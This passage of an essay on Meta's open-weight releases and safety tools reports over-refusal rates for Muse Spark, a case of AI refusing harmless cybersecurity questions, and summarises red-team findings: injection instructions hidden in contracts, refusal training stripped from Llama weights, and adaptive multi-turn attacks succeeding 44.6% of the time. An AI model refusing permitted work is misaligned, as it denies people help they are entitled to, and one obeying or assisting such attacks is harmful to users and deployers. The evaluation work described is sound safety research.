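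Outside comparisons suggest that Llama Guard raises few false alarms but misses a lot of harmful content. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares four guard models on the same items. The last two columns below apply the rates it reports to the invented service with 100 harmful requests and 9,900 harmless ones.

| Guard model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Harmful requests caught | False alarms |
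|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 66 | 475 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 89 | 1,297 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 50 | 376 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 83 | 1,851 |

Real traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms, because benchmarks often include harmless items that look suspicious. Developers would still have to weigh false alarms against missed harm. Those building a homework helper for children might accept WildGuard's extra false alarms to catch more harm, while those building a busy general assistant might prefer Llama Guard.

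Llama Guard 4 does not seem to have closed the gap. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 72.4 out of 100 for Llama Guard 4, 76.2 for Llama Guard 3 and 83.6 for WildGuard on English prompts. In *Exstill* (2026), Llama Guard 4 had the lowest false alarm rate, at 6.8%, but trailed one of the newer guards by 13 to 15 points in English. Both papers come from developers of competing guards, who may have chosen tests that suit their own products, but the results fit the pattern in *Safety-Flag*.

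All of these scores may be too high. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) covers ten guards from seven organizations, including Meta, and finds that they performed worse on newly written prompts than on public ones. One likely reason is that some guards were trained on the public prompts.

Prompt Guard 2's low false-alarm rate has both benefits and drawbacks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measures how often injection detectors flag harmless output from an agent's tools. The two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6% and 0.0% of it. ProtectAI v2, a competing detector, flagged 30.1%, enough to interrupt 69% of tasks. These results suggest that Prompt Guard 2 is much less disruptive to use.

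But a detector that never flags anything also has no false alarms. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), researchers hid hostile instructions in legal contracts and found none of eleven detectors usable. The Prompt Guard models flagged almost nothing, which the researchers attributed to "timidity rather than discrimination". No detector clearly beat a simple search for suspicious phrases. Contracts are a hard test because they are full of legitimate instructions, but companies do want AI to review them.

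### Whether Meta still maintains the tools

Meta now presents the project as Llama Protections. Its *Llama Protections* page advises developers to combine all of the tools with other safeguards and offers a fourth version of CyberSecEval, which adds tests of defensive work. One test, built with the security company CrowdStrike, measures how well models help a team that monitors for attacks, and another measures whether models can repair vulnerable code. Meta announced this version together with a Llama Defenders Program for partner organizations. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) calls CyberSecEval the longest-running suite of its kind.

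People outside Meta still build on the tools. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) explains how to connect LlamaFirewall to OpenAI's coding agent, though one technical blog post is weak evidence of wide use.

There is less evidence of active development. The comparisons from the autumn of 2026 still use Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2, both from 2025, and the paper on CyberSecEval's newest security-monitoring tests dates from September 2025. Meta seems to be doing more to keep the tools available than to improve them. Some of the expertise behind them has moved to Meta's newer models. Cyrus Nikolaidis, who worked on CyberSecEval, Prompt Guard and LlamaFirewall, joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. He lists monitoring for the April 2026 launch of Muse Spark, one of the newer models, among his recent work.

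## Objections to the case and the evidence since

Filters such as Llama Guard protect only the products in which developers install them, and much of the criticism of open release builds on this limit. Critics include David Evan Harris, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta; Elizabeth Seger, who directs technology policy at the British think tank Demos; and Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research. These three were criticizing Meta or discussing open models in general, not responding to Spisak.

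Taken together, the critics argue roughly that once a company publishes a model's weights, people can run the model without any filter, and the company can never take the copies back. The more capable the model is, the more harm those people can do with it. They conclude that at some level of capability a company should keep the weights to itself, even if it was right to release weaker models. Spisak could accept most of this argument and still disagree about where that level is, or about how much good releases do before models reach it.

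### Who runs the safeguards

Spisak's safety tools have no effect on people who choose not to use them. A fraudster can download a Llama model and run it at home without Llama Guard. No company sees his requests, so no company can close his account. The tools still help a clinic a good deal if it downloads the same model and wants to avoid giving patients dangerous advice, because it can install Llama Guard and write its own policy.

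In IRL's *With AIs Wide Open*, Harris worried that a sophisticated attacker, such as an intelligence agency with good hardware and trained engineers, could use Llama 2 to run a large influence campaign. Such an agency would have no reason to install a filter.

The refusals that Meta trained into Llama's chat models provide some protection, but people with the weights can remove those too, as Ladish and his colleagues showed with Llama 2 in 2023.

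Spisak conceded part of this point. When Weights & Biases asked whether someone could get Llama to explain how to build a bomb, he said a determined person could probably do it with any of these models. He proposed that more people study the models and build safety tools in the open. That could make the next model harder to trick, but it doesn't stop someone working on their own copy.

Some of Meta's safeguards for Muse Spark, the closed model it launched in April 2026, depend on Meta running the model itself. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes training the model to refuse dangerous chemistry and biology requests, detecting people who persistently try to misuse it, and looking for worrying patterns in a user's activity over time. The last two safeguards require Meta to see the requests. They matter because refusals are weaker against persistent attackers. Meta AI, the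 finished product, refused 98% of one set of hazardous biology requests. But when another AI model attacked Muse Spark over several turns and adapted to its answers, 44.6% of the attacks succeeded.

Even honest developers have some reason to leave safeguards out. In Meta's tests, Muse Spark on its own refused 11% of harmless cybersecurity questions, and the faster version of Meta AI, with all its defenses, refused 30.3%. A security company building on an open model would be tempted to remove whatever caused such refusals.

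Some researchers are trying to build protection into the model weights. The problem is far from solved, as the title of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) suggests. Its co-authors include Seger and people from Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute. In 2025, some of the same researchers tried removing material about biological threats from the training data so that the model would not learn it. Their models, which had about 7 billion parameters, still lacked this knowledge after a lot of further training on such material, but they could use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. It is unclear how well this method works for much larger models, which may be able to infer the missing information.

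### Whether a release can be corrected

The Weights & Biases interviewer also asked Spisak about the danger of releasing a model that Meta couldn't take back. Spisak said this was in many ways the nature of open source, and that the good should outweigh the harms. He then talked about Linux and the benefits for businesses but gave no estimate of the harms.

Spisak's comparison with Linux is less reassuring than he made it sound. When someone finds a security hole in Linux, programmers locate the faulty code and publish a patch. The people who run Linux servers want to install it because they are the ones at risk, though many are slow to do so.

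Suppose instead that someone finds that an open model gives useful help with a crime. Meta can train and publish a safer version, but the criminal would have to install it, and he prefers the old one; his victims can't install it for him. The problem is also harder to fix, because nobody can pick out a few faulty weights among billions, and retraining may leave other ways to get the same help.

The comparison works better for flaws that hurt the model's own user. If researchers find that a hidden instruction on a web page can take over a shop's AI assistant, the shop wants the fix and can install a new filter or model. Spisak mostly talked about developers in the shop's position.

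The inability to recall an open model is less serious than it first appears, for two reasons. Old weights stay as capable as they were while defenses and rival models improve, so few people now have much reason to fear the original Llama. Closed models can also leak, through theft or distillation. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation. Still, a company that hosts its model can change it for every customer in a day.

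A hypothetical example shows the value of being able to withdraw a model. Suppose a model does 10 units of good a year for five years, with a 5% chance that people find a use for it that causes 300 units of harm a year. A company that hosts the model notices the harm after a year and withdraws the model, but if it has released the weights, the harm continues for all five years.

Hosted: 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × (10 − 300) = 33

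Released: 50 − 0.05 × 300 × 5 = −25

Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of serious harm is 5% and releasing the weights would need to do 58 units of extra good to be the better choice. If the chance is 1%, it would need to do only about 12. People who agree about the benefits can therefore disagree about release because they estimate the risk differently. "The good should outweigh the harms" is a sensible rule, but the company has to estimate the harms before it releases the weights, because it can't reverse the decision later.

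Seger's work is about how to make that judgment. Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI* discusses a 2023 paper in which she and her co-authors weighed the risks and benefits of opening highly capable models and looked for other ways to get the same benefits. For instance, a company could let outside researchers study a model without publishing it. That would provide some of the red teaming Spisak wanted, but it wouldn't let the clinic run the model privately or let people in Cameroon adapt it to their French, so a good part of his case would remain.

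### Marginal risk as models improve

In September 2023, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology (no relation to David Evan Harris) told a private meeting of senators and tech executives that Llama 2 had given his engineers a detailed guide to making anthrax as a weapon. Mark Zuckerberg replied that people could already find such guides on the internet. He was arguing about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. By this reasoning, withholding a model protects nobody if a library book contains the same information.

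Spisak was similarly unalarmed that autumn. He told Weights & Biases that he wouldn't go as far as worrying about bioweapons, which he called the topic of the year, though he added that nothing was impossible with these models. He seemed more interested in insecure code and everyday harmful content, which was a reasonable order of priorities for Llama 2.

The library argument gets weaker as models get better at answering questions a book can't, such as why an experiment failed. Harvard's Belfer Center considers lower barriers to misuse the most immediate risk where AI meets biology, because language models and open biological tools can help people reason through and troubleshoot laboratory procedures.

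By April 2026, Meta had found that Muse Spark did much better than human experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Under that framework, Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" for chemistry and biology before safeguards, meaning Meta couldn't rule out that the model would substantially help someone cause a catastrophe.

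Meta also compared Muse Spark with three open models, which it didn't name, on tasks that tend to hold up people trying to make or use such weapons. The scores are percentages:

| Tasks | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

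These results support both sides. Muse Spark scored no higher than open model A on biology and about 13 points higher on chemistry, so someone could argue that Meta had little reason to withhold it. But open model A is evidence that the public can now download abilities that Meta considers dangerous. Muse Spark scored 21 points higher than model C, which is also open, on biology and 67 points higher on chemistry.

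The answer depends on the baseline, which each release changes for the next. If every company adds only a little to what is already available, each can truthfully call its contribution small while the total keeps growing. But one company achieves little by holding back alone. The critics would do better to press for a rule that covers every developer than to single out Meta.

High test scores don't show that a novice could build a weapon, because he would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. The intelligence agency in David Evan Harris's example could probably train its own model or adapt another one, so withholding Llama would have done little to hinder it. An expert tutor would make more difference to a person with bad intentions and no training, who has fewer alternatives.

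The evidence on hacking is less worrying for Muse Spark. It solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a standard set of hacking exercises, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93%. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that it could carry out many individual techniques but couldn't link them into a complete attack. Meta rated the model's cyber risk as moderate or lower. On a test of manipulating people, another skill attackers use, the open models were not far behind Muse Spark, which scored 57.3. Kimi K2.5 scored 54.0, Qwen3 47.2 and DeepSeek V3 41.2.

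Those results are from the spring, and stronger models have since done more. When Zuckerberg published an essay in favor of open AI in August, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If open models become as good at hacking, their makers won't be able to take them offline after such an incident, as the developer of a closed model can.

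### What Meta and Reflection did in 2026

Spisak had already left Meta when it launched Muse Spark on 8 April. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the launch a clean break with Llama, although Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models. According to Telecom Live's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*, Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, later told Bloomberg that the company hadn't released the weights because the model had "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", particularly biological risk. He thought other labs were running into the same problem.

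Meta's safety report fits that explanation. It also covers only a closed release. Meta assumed that users would not have the weights, so it didn't do a test that an open release would have needed, which is to see what happens if someone deliberately retrains the model to be harmful.

In August Meta returned to open models with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. According to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, Zuckerberg wrote that restricting the open source ecosystem would be a mistake. He also said that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check whether releases met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). If the board can block a release, its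 review would be a bigger change than any of Meta's filters, because it would take place before the weights are public.

On 15 October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at a time. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it runs on two high-end Apple desktops with a terabyte of memory between them. A criminal group could easily afford these computers, though they are expensive for a hobbyist. Many people will instead use the model through hosting companies, which can still filter requests.

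Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because of the risks of open weights, and reported that the model met its framework's thresholds for release. It promised a full evaluation report later. In April Meta had relied partly on monitoring users to bring Muse Spark's biological risk down to an acceptable level, but it can't monitor people who run the open model on their own computers. The announcement doesn't explain why Meta considered the risk acceptable without monitoring. The extra training may have made up for the difference, Meta may have removed some of the model's dangerous knowledge, or it may have decided that other open models had already made that knowledge available. If Meta relied on the extra training, the decision depends on how well that training survives deliberate attempts to undo it, and the announcement includes no results on this.

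Meta's announcement doesn't mention a new guard model either, whereas Llama 3.1 came with two new filters. The announcement does direct developers to tools for customizing the model, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes support for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Developers can still use Llama Guard with Muse Spark 1.2, but safety tools were a smaller part of this release than of the ones Spisak promoted.

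Spisak's new employer, Reflection, did somewhat better on this point. On 16 October it published the weights of Beam, a model with about 500 billion parameters. The release included code for fine-tuning the model and tools for measuring how customization changes its abilities and safety guardrails, according to *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026). These tools address Spisak's worry in 2023 that developers who adapt a model can't tell whether the result is safe. They would be useful to the clinic, but the fraudster could also use them to check that he had removed the guardrails.

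### Safety and money in Meta's change

Three days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept its weights closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Wang said Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Kitson contrasts such secrecy with Zuckerberg's suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

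In 2024, Spisak told Sequoia Capital that openness was no "flash in the pan" for Meta, but he wouldn't rule out a change. (The transcript reads "I wouldn't never say never", which is presumably a slip.) His caution proved justified within two years, though he hadn't mentioned dangerous capabilities as a possible reason for a change.

Meta's turn away from open models also has a commercial explanation, since a company that sells access to its best model has an obvious reason not to publish the weights. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, places the turn after Meta's $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI, Wang's former company, in 2025. In 2024 Spisak told Sequoia Capital that Meta could afford to give Llama away because it wasn't selling a cloud service. That is no longer true in the same way, because in July 2026 Meta offered developers Muse Spark 1.1 through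 an API, with what Zuckerberg called "aggressive pricing". According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), Muse Wonder is available through the same API and through Meta's coding product, and only that product's subscribers get the fullest version.

The safety explanation is stronger for April than for October. Muse Spark had no API at launch, so publishing its weights would not yet have cost Meta sales, though Meta may already have been planning to sell access. The model also had a documented biological risk. With Muse Wonder, Meta had both safety and commercial reasons to keep the model closed, and the decision alone doesn't show which mattered more. The return to open models also had a business side. Ars Technica saw Zuckerberg's August essay partly as an attempt to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Muse Spark Open's licence has commercial limits.

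Both explanations are probably right, and they are hard to separate because opening a slightly older model while selling the newest one is consistent with both. The delay gives Meta time to test a model and see how people misuse the hosted version, and it protects sales. Reflection has different incentives, since Beam is its first large language model and the company already promotes itself as a maker of open models. It would probably find it awkward to withhold a later model if its own tests showed the kind of biological risk that Meta found in Muse Spark.
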